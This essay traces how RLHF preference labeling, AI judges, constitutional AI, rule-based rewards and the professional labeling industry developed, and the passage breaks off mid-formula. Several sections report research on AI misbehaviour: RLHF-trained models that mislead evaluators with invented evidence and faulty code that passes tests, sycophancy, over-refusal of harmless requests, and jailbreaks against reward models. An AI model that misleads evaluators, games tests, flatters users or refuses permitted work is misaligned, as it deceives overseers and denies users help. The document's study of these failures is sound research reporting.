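| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
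| 75% | 75% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

A penalty of 1 would reproduce the labelers' split exactly, but it would also allow much less improvement on questions where they nearly all agree. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The reward model fits the 60/40 split exactly. With one label per comparison, it has to work out the split from other people's choices between similar answers.
- The original model was equally likely to give either answer. If it had written B 58 times as often as A, the trained model would write them equally often.
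- Nobody rescales the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.
- Training reaches the ideal model. In practice it may stop well before that.

The 60/40 split is also ambiguous. It could mean that 60 people out of 100 always prefer A, or that all 100 are undecided and choose A 60% of the time. The reward model learns the same scores in both cases.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, found signs that real training loses information at the same stage. They studied how people weigh conflicting principles. For example, a worried patient might get an accurate answer, a referral to a doctor or some reassurance, and labelers who care about all three may still rank them differently. Reward models could closely match how labelers weighed such principles, but reinforcement learning did not reliably pass that weighting on to the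 language model.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons combines the preferences of many labelers into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot and adds them up. For pooled comparisons, this amounts to averaging the share of labelers who prefer an answer to each of the others.

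Suppose 60% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers answer A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. If nobody had compared A or B with C, A would have scored higher than B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head vote. A's supporters could also make A win by all falsely claiming to prefer C to B.

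The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real labelers compare only answers that the language model wrote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can give a vast range of answers and changes as people label its answers.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its users' choices. Most users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80% of users and the information costs each of them 1 point of annoyance, while it is worth 10 points to each low-income student. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of

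$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2 \text{ points}$$

but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A model fitted to numerical ratings would recover it, but only if everyone used the scale in the same way, which OpenAI's labelers did not. OpenAI dropped ratings in 2019 partly because labelers could cheat its quality filter, so difficulty managing labelers may have contributed to the loss of information about the average. Giving more weight to strong preferences, as ratings do, also has risks, because the people with the most extreme views would have the most influence.

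### Mistakes that labelers share

Even when labelers agree closely, they may all be making the same mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident style could cause such mistakes. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers looked for errors in these texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

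The crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and more of them in the confident answers. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 and gave higher ratings to more confident answers, with a correlation of 0.68. In an earlier test, factual errors had lowered such ratings much less than a refusal to answer did.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In that earlier test, the researchers sometimes included an answer to a completely different request, and crowdworkers rated it below the other answer over 97% of the time. But checking a fact takes more effort than noticing that an answer is off topic. The researchers thought that trained and better-motivated labelers might do better, but they didn't test this. They also found that Llama 2-Chat sounded more confident than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. They called this only preliminary evidence that RLHF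 increases confidence, because the models differed in other ways too.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people evaluating model answers under a time limit. They recruited 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long story was correct. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. RLHF made people more likely to approve the models' answers but hardly improved the answers.

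| Task | Source of the reward during training | Wrong answers people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | Earlier judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about stories | Visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote.

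A later check of the code casts doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward a persuasive argument but not check it. When the team corrected these problems and used a newer model, training on the Chatbot Arena reward raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with people.

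Even without these faults, the experiment would provide little evidence about rushed labeling, because the people who judged the arguments earlier had no time limit. Only the people who evaluated the finished models did. Wen and colleagues also didn't test whether these evaluators would have caught more errors with an hour to read.

The word "delve" is the clearest popular example of labelers' influence on a model. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found that "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Because such words are more common in Nigerian English, the journalist Alex Hern had suggested that ChatGPT picked them up from African labelers.

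The evidence for this explanation is weak. Juzek and Ward looked at collections of text in several national varieties of English and did not find that the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common in any of them. However, most of these collections contain only about a million words, which is very few for studying rare words. The best-known African labelers, Sama's employees in Kenya, sorted harmful text for a filter rather than comparing ChatGPT's answers.

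In their first experiment, Juzek and Ward asked people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words, but the results were inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they already associated the word with AI.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.2 before and after instruction tuning and training on human preferences to find words that had become more common. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million. They then recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between pairs of abstracts on the same topic. After the researchers removed careless participants, 52.4% of choices favored the abstract with more of these words.

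A preference this small would be hard to notice in any one labeler's work. But with a penalty of 0.1 and the other assumptions of the 60/40 example, training would increase it from 52.4% to 72%.

The result makes it plausible that human feedback contributes to the overuse of certain words, but it doesn't show that African English is the reason. The researchers had removed every abstract that contained "delve", and they didn't test people from other regions for comparison. Juzek and Ward mention age, dialect and haste as possible causes, and they explain that people who skim an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Of the three, only haste would clearly result from how companies organize the work.

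### Keeping each labeler's answers separate

One alternative is to record who made each choice and why that person might see things differently. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries through the research platform Prolific. Participants first described their background, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then talked with 21 models, and about a third of the conversations were meant to be about something controversial where they lived. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what counts as a good answer.

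Participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings because researchers can convert them into rankings but can't convert rankings into ratings. They accepted that ratings are more tiring to give and harder to compare between people.

The participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about whether a model should share their values. Those scores averaged 54 and were spread widely above and below that average.

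PRISM was cheap by the standards of commercial labeling. Participants took 70 minutes on average at £9 an hour, so their time cost

$$1{,}500 \times \frac{70}{60} \times £9 = £15{,}750$$

before the platform's fees. The 1,750 hours are less than 4% of the time that Llama 2's comparisons would have taken at two minutes each. The harder problem was finding the right people. Most of Prolific's workers outside the UK and US live in Europe and North America, so the team ran separate studies in 33 countries to get a better balance. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

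Two years later, 530 of the participants returned to test models trained on the PRISM data. For Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, each person talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model
- a model whose instructions described the participant
- a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences
- a model that had also learned a short numerical code for each participant from that person's own ratings

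People preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two, but the model with individual codes was only slightly better than the pooled one. The pooled model may have learned some individual differences indirectly, because people with different tastes tend to ask about different things. Participants gave only about 46 ratings each on average, which may be too few to learn much about one person. Both kinds of training also made the models more long-winded and more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter or agree with the user, and keeping people's ratings separate doesn't correct a weakness that most of them share.

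The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. Its overall ranking of the four models was similar to the participants' ranking, but it predicted individual choices far less well than people's own earlier choices did. Simulated participants would have cost less than the £12 an hour paid to real ones, but they couldn't replace real participants for this purpose.

Other methods try to preserve disagreement without data on who the labelers were. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small, weighted group. If 60% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. Each reward model is used to train a separate language model. A company can then show users answers from several of these language models, let users choose a model, or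 pick one at random according to the weights.

Halpern and colleagues proved that a small group of reward models is enough to approximate the labelers' split well. Finding a group that matches the split perfectly can be computationally infeasible even for a single prompt, so they add one reward model at a time, choosing each to reduce the remaining error. In their experiments, the resulting group matched the split better than the best possible single reward model.

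Their method takes more labor because several people have to answer the same question to measure the split on each comparison. With five labelers, a true 60/40 preference for A produces a majority for B about 32% of the time. With 25 labelers this still happens about 15% of the time, although a model can reduce such errors by learning from similar comparisons. Collecting five labels on every Llama 2 comparison would have taken about 236,000 hours instead of 47,000.

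In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) present a method that finds the main ways preferences differ in a set of anonymous comparisons. It then infers what each new user wants from their answers to a few questions. In a driving simulation, for example, one user may care most about speed and another about keeping to the right lane. So far the team has tested the method on simulated driving and robots, not on language models.

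### When one standard is better

When labelers disagree on a factual question, often one of them is wrong. OpenAI's researchers had settled most of their disagreements about summaries by discussing them. Buyl and colleagues found that labelers often used their discretion arbitrarily. A model that reproduced all this variation would also reproduce the labelers' mistakes.

The case for a shared standard is stronger for safety. If 5% of labelers approve of an answer that explains how to make a poison, a system that chose among reward models in proportion to labelers' views could give that answer to one user in 20. Halpern and colleagues accept that a single standard may be appropriate for safety, and show how to remove reward models that reflect extreme views while staying close to the overall split in labelers' views. DeepMind's work on Sparrow showed that people agree more about harm when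 they have a specific rule to apply.

But a company can enforce one standard and still use disagreement as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some labelers had chosen the more helpful reply and others had judged how harmful the replies were. The models gave each answer a range of possible scores, which was wide when the two kinds of judgment conflicted. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that scored each answer by the low end of its range did so 13% of the time, was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness, and required no additional labeling.

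### Labeling practice or mathematics

Labeling companies treated disagreement as error long before anyone trained a chatbot, but AI laboratories seem to have arrived at the same approach separately. The 2017 experiments with simulated robots already used a single reward for everyone, and labeling vendors had little influence on them. Reinforcement learning needs one number to maximize, and most of the robot tasks had a true score, so a person who chose the worse clip had made a mistake. According to Kalra and colleagues, most later RLHF methods still assume a single underlying reward and in effect treat disagreement as noise.

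Hiring different labelers would not change the calculation either. If 60 of 100 professors preferred answer A, the ideal trained model would still give it 98% of the time.

Labeling practice probably made disagreement among labelers harder to see. Most comparisons got only one label, so a laboratory couldn't tell whether people would have split 60/40 or 95/5 on a particular pair of answers. Collecting one label per comparison saved money, and would have saved more with more expert labelers. Recording who gave each label would have cost almost nothing, since companies already did so to check labelers' work. OpenAI therefore had the information it needed to study how its labelers' preferences differed, but it trained one reward model on all their choices.

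## Written principles and AI judges in place of labelers, 2022–2026

In late 2022 Anthropic began using a language model instead of people to judge which of two replies was more harmful. The model judged replies by short written principles, which the researchers called a constitution. Many of the researchers had worked on Anthropic's human comparisons earlier that year, and they made the change partly because of problems with those comparisons.

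### How constitutional AI works

The method in *Constitutional AI* starts with a model that has learned from human comparisons to be helpful, but not to turn down harmful requests. In the first stage, this model rewrites its own answers:

1. The model gets a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and recommends an app for it.
2. An instruction tells the model to explain what is harmful about its answer. It writes that hacking is an invasion of privacy and may be illegal.
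3. Another instruction tells it to remove the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. Software repeats the second and third steps until there are four revisions, each time picking one of 16 principles at random.

The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models revised their answers about as well without them. The researchers kept the criticism step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

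The second stage is RLHF with a model in the labeler's place. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to a harmful request. A separate feedback model gets the conversation, both replies and a randomly chosen principle. Under one principle, the feedback model picks the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The reward model learns from the probability that the feedback model assigns to each choice. Training on these probabilities worked much better than rounding every judgment to a definite choice.

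In another version, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before judging, and it nearly always gave one reply a probability close to 100%. Models trained on these judgments gave extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. At 60%, the reward model learns the same score difference as it would if 60 of 100 labelers had preferred that reply.

With too much training, some models still became harsh, or told almost anyone who made a harmful request "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

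### The human labels that remained, and Anthropic's reasons

People still did a large part of the work:

| | From people | From AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons to test the trained models | 18,409 | 0 |

The researchers gave four reasons for trying the method. They wanted to study how AI could help supervise other AI systems, which might one day outperform people. They wanted an assistant that explained its objections to a harmful request, since their earlier one often just refused to answer. They wanted the goals of training to be readable, because nobody can summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. And they wanted to change those goals without collecting new labels each time.

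Only the last reason is directly about labor. Crowdworkers had rewarded the assistant's evasive replies, but their instructions seem to have been the problem, because Anthropic had asked them only which reply was more harmful, and refusing to answer is harmless. When the researchers tested the new models, they told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objections if both were equally harmless. Workers could evidently follow a better instruction, although these workers came from Surge AI and the earlier ones from Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Anthropic could have used the same instruction to collect new training data from people, but it would have needed tens of thousands of new comparisons.

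Crowdworkers preferred the new models to those trained on human judgments of harm. The test favored the new models, because the workers who provided the older labels had not been told to mark down evasive replies. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of AI feedback from that of a better instruction.

The method also needed models that could judge harm. The researchers tested models of different sizes on 438 pairs of replies and found that larger ones were more accurate, especially when they reasoned in writing first. They expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to match reward models trained on human labels. A laboratory with the same complaints about its labelers in 2019 could not have replaced them, because no model was good enough.

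### AI labels tested against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a fairer comparison at Google. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared for OpenAI and Anthropic, and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, compare them again. They then trained one small model with the human choices and another with the AI choices. Human raters judged the results:

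| Task | Measure | Trained with human labels | Trained with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Preferred to the model before RLHF | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | Preferred to the model before RLHF | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks could be due to chance. Raters who compared the two models directly liked them about equally. Both models had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their success rates on Reddit posts to 61% and 59%.

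Lee and colleagues tested PaLM 2 only on pairs of summaries about which the human labeler had felt confident, and it chose the same summary as the labeler 78% of the time. They compare this with the 73–77% agreement among people in OpenAI's project, but the pairs they used were presumably easier, so the figure makes the AI labeler look better than it was.

The team estimated the cost of an AI label from the price of GPT-4, which was 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 written. An average request had 830 tokens and the model's reasoning had 61. The model judged each pair twice, with the order of the summaries reversed the second time, so a label cost

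$$2 \times \left(\frac{830 \times 0.03}{1{,}000} + \frac{61 \times 0.06}{1{,}000}\right) \approx 0.06 \text{ dollars}$$

The estimate for a human label used Google Cloud's price of about 11 cents per 50 words. The post and two summaries averaged 304 words, so a label cost 67 cents. Even at the lower rate of $12.50 an hour that Sama charged OpenAI, a comparison that takes about a minute would cost about 21 cents, roughly three and a half times the AI price.

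Lee and colleagues also tried doing without a reward model. While the small model trained, an AI judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10. If $P(i)$ is the probability the judge gives to rating $i$, the answer's score is

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

so a judge that gives 50% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 20% to a 6 produces a score of 7.1. Raters preferred the summaries from this method to those from an ordinary reward model 60% of the time, when both used the same AI labeler.

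OpenAI had dropped both ratings from 1 to 10 and continuous collection after its 2019 experiments, partly because labelers' work was hard to check. A single unchanging AI judge applies the same standard throughout and answers without a half-hour wait. The researchers' stated reason for the new method was that a reward model goes out of date as the answers change, which was also the original reason for continuous collection. The return of both practices is good evidence that the difficulty of managing people had affected these choices. It doesn't show that ratings are better than comparisons, because the new method also left out the reward model.

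### Crowdworkers start using language models

By 2023 language models were also competing with crowdworkers on ordinary labeling tasks. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had ChatGPT sort tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar categories. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than workers on Mechanical Turk, and cost less than a third of a cent per label. The team still relied on people for the correct answers, which came from research assistants it had trained.

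Some crowdworkers had begun to use these models. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid people on Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted in text, and trained software to recognize machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

Because workers were paid by the piece, their use of language models was predictable. The usual checks probably wouldn't catch it, because they are designed to detect careless answers and a language model's answers are often good. A laboratory could therefore pay human rates for AI text, which gave it another reason to use a model directly or to hire people it knew. But these findings can't explain why the move to AI feedback began, because Anthropic had already published its method in December 2022.

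### OpenAI replaces safety labels with graded rules

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI describe human data as costly and slow to collect, and say that it can go out of date whenever the safety guidelines change. Labelers also filled gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. When they ranked replies to people who mentioned harming themselves, some favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use in other countries.

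The researchers had to write detailed instructions for labelers anyway, and noticed that a language model could follow them too. It did so more accurately when it answered one narrow question at a time, so they split the guidelines into yes/no statements, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticizes the user". For each statement $i$, a grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that it is true. The total reward is

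$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained on people's judgments of helpfulness, and the weights $w_i$ determine how much each statement counts.

Suppose an apology has a weight of 0.5 and criticism of the user has a weight of −2. A polite refusal with a 0.9 probability of containing an apology and a 0.1 probability of containing criticism gains 0.25 points. A refusal that apologizes but scolds the user, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, loses 1.15 points. Software sets the actual weights using example replies that a model deliberately wrote to be good or bad, so that replies rank in the order the guidelines require.

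These narrow questions resemble the ones ImageNet's workers answered about photographs and the rules Sparrow's raters applied. OpenAI's researchers used them because they suited a language model, so paying workers by the piece can't be the only reason for asking small, simple questions. The team also kept the industry's way of checking work. They labeled 518 replies themselves (the "Gold set") and adjusted the grader's instructions until its answers matched theirs. On these items, the largest grader was right 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

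For comparison, the team trained another model on safety labels from people who had done similar work for months. They rated four replies to each request from 1 to 7. Researchers then judged how often each model avoided unsafe content and how often it answered harmless requests:

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Answered harmless requests | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
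| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With graded rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused too much. The model trained with graded rules did only slightly better overall than the one with no safety training, and the difference is within the margin of error. The benefit was clearer on a set of unsafe requests from real users. By an automatic measure, the model trained with graded rules avoided unsafe content on 96% of them, compared with 69% for the model with no safety training.

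The first model trained on human labels had been much worse, refusing every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless requests in its training data included an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had not learned to give such refusals low scores. The researchers had asked labelers for varied replies but had not told them how often to include a refusal. They noticed the shortage only after training and fixed the data by adding refusals from a list of about 50.

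The instructions were at fault, as they were with Anthropic's evasive assistant, and professors working as labelers would have followed them too. With human labels, the mistake was slow to discover and expensive to correct, whereas researchers using an AI grader can rewrite the question and regrade everything. The grader's speed and lower cost explain OpenAI's change better than any lack of skill among its labelers.

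### Training on reasoning about a written policy

Later in 2024, OpenAI stopped relying on people to write examples of safe behavior for its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach these models the text of the company's safety policies. A model receives a request along with the relevant policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A second model removes the poor examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes a model on the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the request, so the model has to learn the policy's contents.

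Reinforcement learning follows, in which a judge model scores answers against the policy. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, compares this to RLHF with an AI in place of the human labelers.

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), who developed the method at OpenAI, report that it needs no human-written reasoning or answers. The trained models were harder to trick and refused fewer harmless requests. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the change as a move from rules a model absorbs through labels to rules it learns to reason about.

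Paying people to write such reasoning would have been expensive, since writing even a short explanation takes much longer than making a choice. This made deliberative alignment attractive, but the method also required models that could reason at length about a policy, which OpenAI had only just developed.

### Principles that come with reasons

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. It is much longer than the 2022 list of principles, and much of it explains the reasons for the principles. Claude uses it to produce training data, including conversations and rankings of possible replies.

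OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and reorganized it in October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a reason largely unrelated to labelers: as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

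According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec. It said it was exploring training methods to help models internalize the principles and learn why they matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in practice. He objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

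For thousands of labelers to give the same answer, they need detailed rules, like the 43 pages on labeling clothes that Dzieza had to read. A model that understands the reasons for a rule may need fewer details. That would be a change from labeling practice, but it is too early to tell how well the new training methods work.

### What people still decide

Labelers used to have some influence over what counted as a good answer, even if nobody had asked for their opinion. The move to written principles gave more of that influence to company employees. Anthropic's researchers chose their 2022 principles in what they called an "ad hoc" way, and thought that a larger group of people should rewrite them. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on a policy. OpenAI writes the Model Spec itself.

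The judge model also somewhat influences the result, because principles can conflict. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that, in its earlier training, the model used one randomly chosen principle at a time. That method doesn't settle what to do when an accurate answer would frighten a worried patient. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet weighed principles quite differently from the people who made the judgments in two datasets of safety comparisons. Those people's judgments were often arbitrary, so the models were not necessarily worse, but they were not neutral replacements.

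People still test the results. Three raters judged each set of answers in Google's experiment, and OpenAI's researchers did the human evaluation of their graded rules themselves. OpenAI tested how well models followed the February 2025 Model Spec by running a pilot study with over 1,000 users and using AI-written requests that experts had reviewed, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*.

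### The biases of AI judges

AI judges are trained on human writing and choices, so they could pass on the habits of earlier labelers. If so, a laboratory that replaced its labelers with AI judges would still be training on the labelers' preferences, but could no longer ask the labelers to explain them.

The main experiments give this objection only limited support. Google's AI labeler had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's grader had learned from examples of helpful conversations, and the feedback model in Anthropic's basic version had only been pretrained. None of the three had learned from a reward model trained on labelers' comparisons. The risk is greater when the judge is a fully trained assistant. Anthropic used a model trained with RLHF when it wanted the judge to write out its reasoning. GPT-4o, when used as a judge, preferred wrong but well-presented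 math answers from a model trained on LIMA's data.

AI judges also have biases that don't seem to come from labelers. Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest version chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. If the models had learned this bias from people, they would probably have favored the same position. Averaging the results from both orders reduces the problem but requires twice as much computing.

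Other mistakes are harder to average out because a model can make the same one every time. Labeling companies ask several people the same question because different people make partly different mistakes, and repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute. When Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 reason through each comparison 16 times, with some randomness, and averaged the results, its agreement with human labelers fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%.

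Mu and colleagues warn that AI feedback can magnify a model's biases and suggest combining it with human data. Lee and colleagues still regard human experts, trained to apply strict policies, as the gold standard for fields such as medicine and law.

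## The labeling industry turns to professionals, tests and rubrics, 2023–2026

AI companies spent more on human work than before, even though AI judges that cost a few cents per label could have put the labeling vendors out of business. Between 2023 and 2026, much of the money moved from generalists making quick comparisons to doctors, lawyers and programmers writing tests and scoring criteria. Vendors had to change to suit the AI companies' methods, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had changed its methods partly because of what a vendor's labelers could do.

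### Recruiting firms enter the labeling business

Appen, whose contractors had rated search results from home, was one of the first labeling companies to decline. It told investors in January 2024 that Google was ending a contract that had brought in $82.8 million in 2023, about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to make its supplier relationships more efficient and didn't mention training methods, so Appen's decline is weak evidence that new methods changed the market. Sama's liquidation, which was under way in November 2026, is even weaker evidence because the company blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

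Surge AI grew while charging much more than its competitors. Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 after struggling to get good labels at Twitter, Google and Facebook. According to Contrary Research, which studies private technology companies, Surge checked a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had labeled by emotion. Surge's own labelers, who knew American internet culture, judged 30% of the labels to be badly wrong. The workers had labeled one sarcastic post about cold McDonald's food as "love".

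Surge still uses hidden test questions, as CrowdFlower did in 2010, and still hires generalists. In August 2026 it advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for engineers, lawyers, doctors and finance specialists.

Several of its new competitors had never labeled images at all:

| Vendor | Original business | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Appen | Speech data | $273 million in 2023 |
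| Scale AI | Labeling images for self-driving cars | $870 million in 2024 |
| Surge AI | Labeled datasets | $1.2 billion in 2024 |
| Turing | Finding software engineers for companies | About $300 million a year |
| Handshake | Finding jobs for students | $1 billion a year at its 2026 pace |
| Mercor | Finding engineers for companies | $2 billion a year at its mid-2026 pace |

The figures for Handshake and Mercor are gross, so they include what the companies pay contractors. All the figures except Appen's come from Contrary Research.

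Turing, Handshake and Mercor started as recruiting companies. Turing entered the labeling business in 2022, when OpenAI hired it to help train Codex, a programming model. The older vendors knew how to teach thousands of people to apply the same rules, while recruiters knew how to find specialists such as tax lawyers. The recruiters' success is good evidence that AI companies' needs reshaped the industry.

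### Scale AI loses customers, and generalists lose work

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI laboratory. Scale's other customers now had to send their training plans to a company partly owned by a competitor. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts, and Surge and Mercor took much of the business.

This was mainly a dispute about trust, but OpenAI told Bloomberg it had begun reducing its work with Scale months earlier because it wanted more specialized data. In July, Scale laid off about 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. In September, Scale closed a team of generalist contractors in Dallas.

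xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, gave a clearer reason for its cuts. That same month it dismissed about 500 people, roughly a third of its labeling team. It told staff by email that it was moving its focus from general "AI tutors" to specialists, and announced that it would make the specialist team ten times larger.

### Rewards from automatic checks

One reason generalists became less important is that some training no longer needed anyone to judge the answers. With a verifiable reward, a program checks each answer and gives

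$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

For a math problem, the program compares the model's final number with the known answer. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, described training a pretrained model with automatic checks on its answers and their format, without first giving it any demonstrations. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

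DeepSeek's researchers had technical reasons for doing without a reward model. In long training runs, a language model tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly, and retraining the reward model complicates training.

People still have to supply the problems and the correct answers or tests, and models trained with poor tests learn bad habits, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

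The larger limitation is that most work has no such test. Dzieza's 2026 Verge feature on professional labelers, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), gives financial analysis and advertising copy as examples. AI companies had found that chatbots trained on people's ratings sounded clever but were still unreliable, while models improved quickly at programming, where software could check the results. The companies then spent billions of dollars on professionals who could write down what counts as good work in other fields.

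### How a rubric becomes a reward

The result is usually a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers to a particular request. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord can keep a deposit because the carpet is worn. A lawyer writes five criteria and gives each a weight, and a judge model decides which of them each answer meets:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
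| Explains that landlords usually can't charge for normal wear | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Points out that the rules depend on where the tenant lives | 5 | No | Yes |
| Suggests asking in writing for a list of deductions | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses language a non-lawyer can follow | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Cites a court case that doesn't exist | −10 | No | Yes |

Let $w_i$ be the points for criterion $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the number of points the answer earns divided by the most it could earn:

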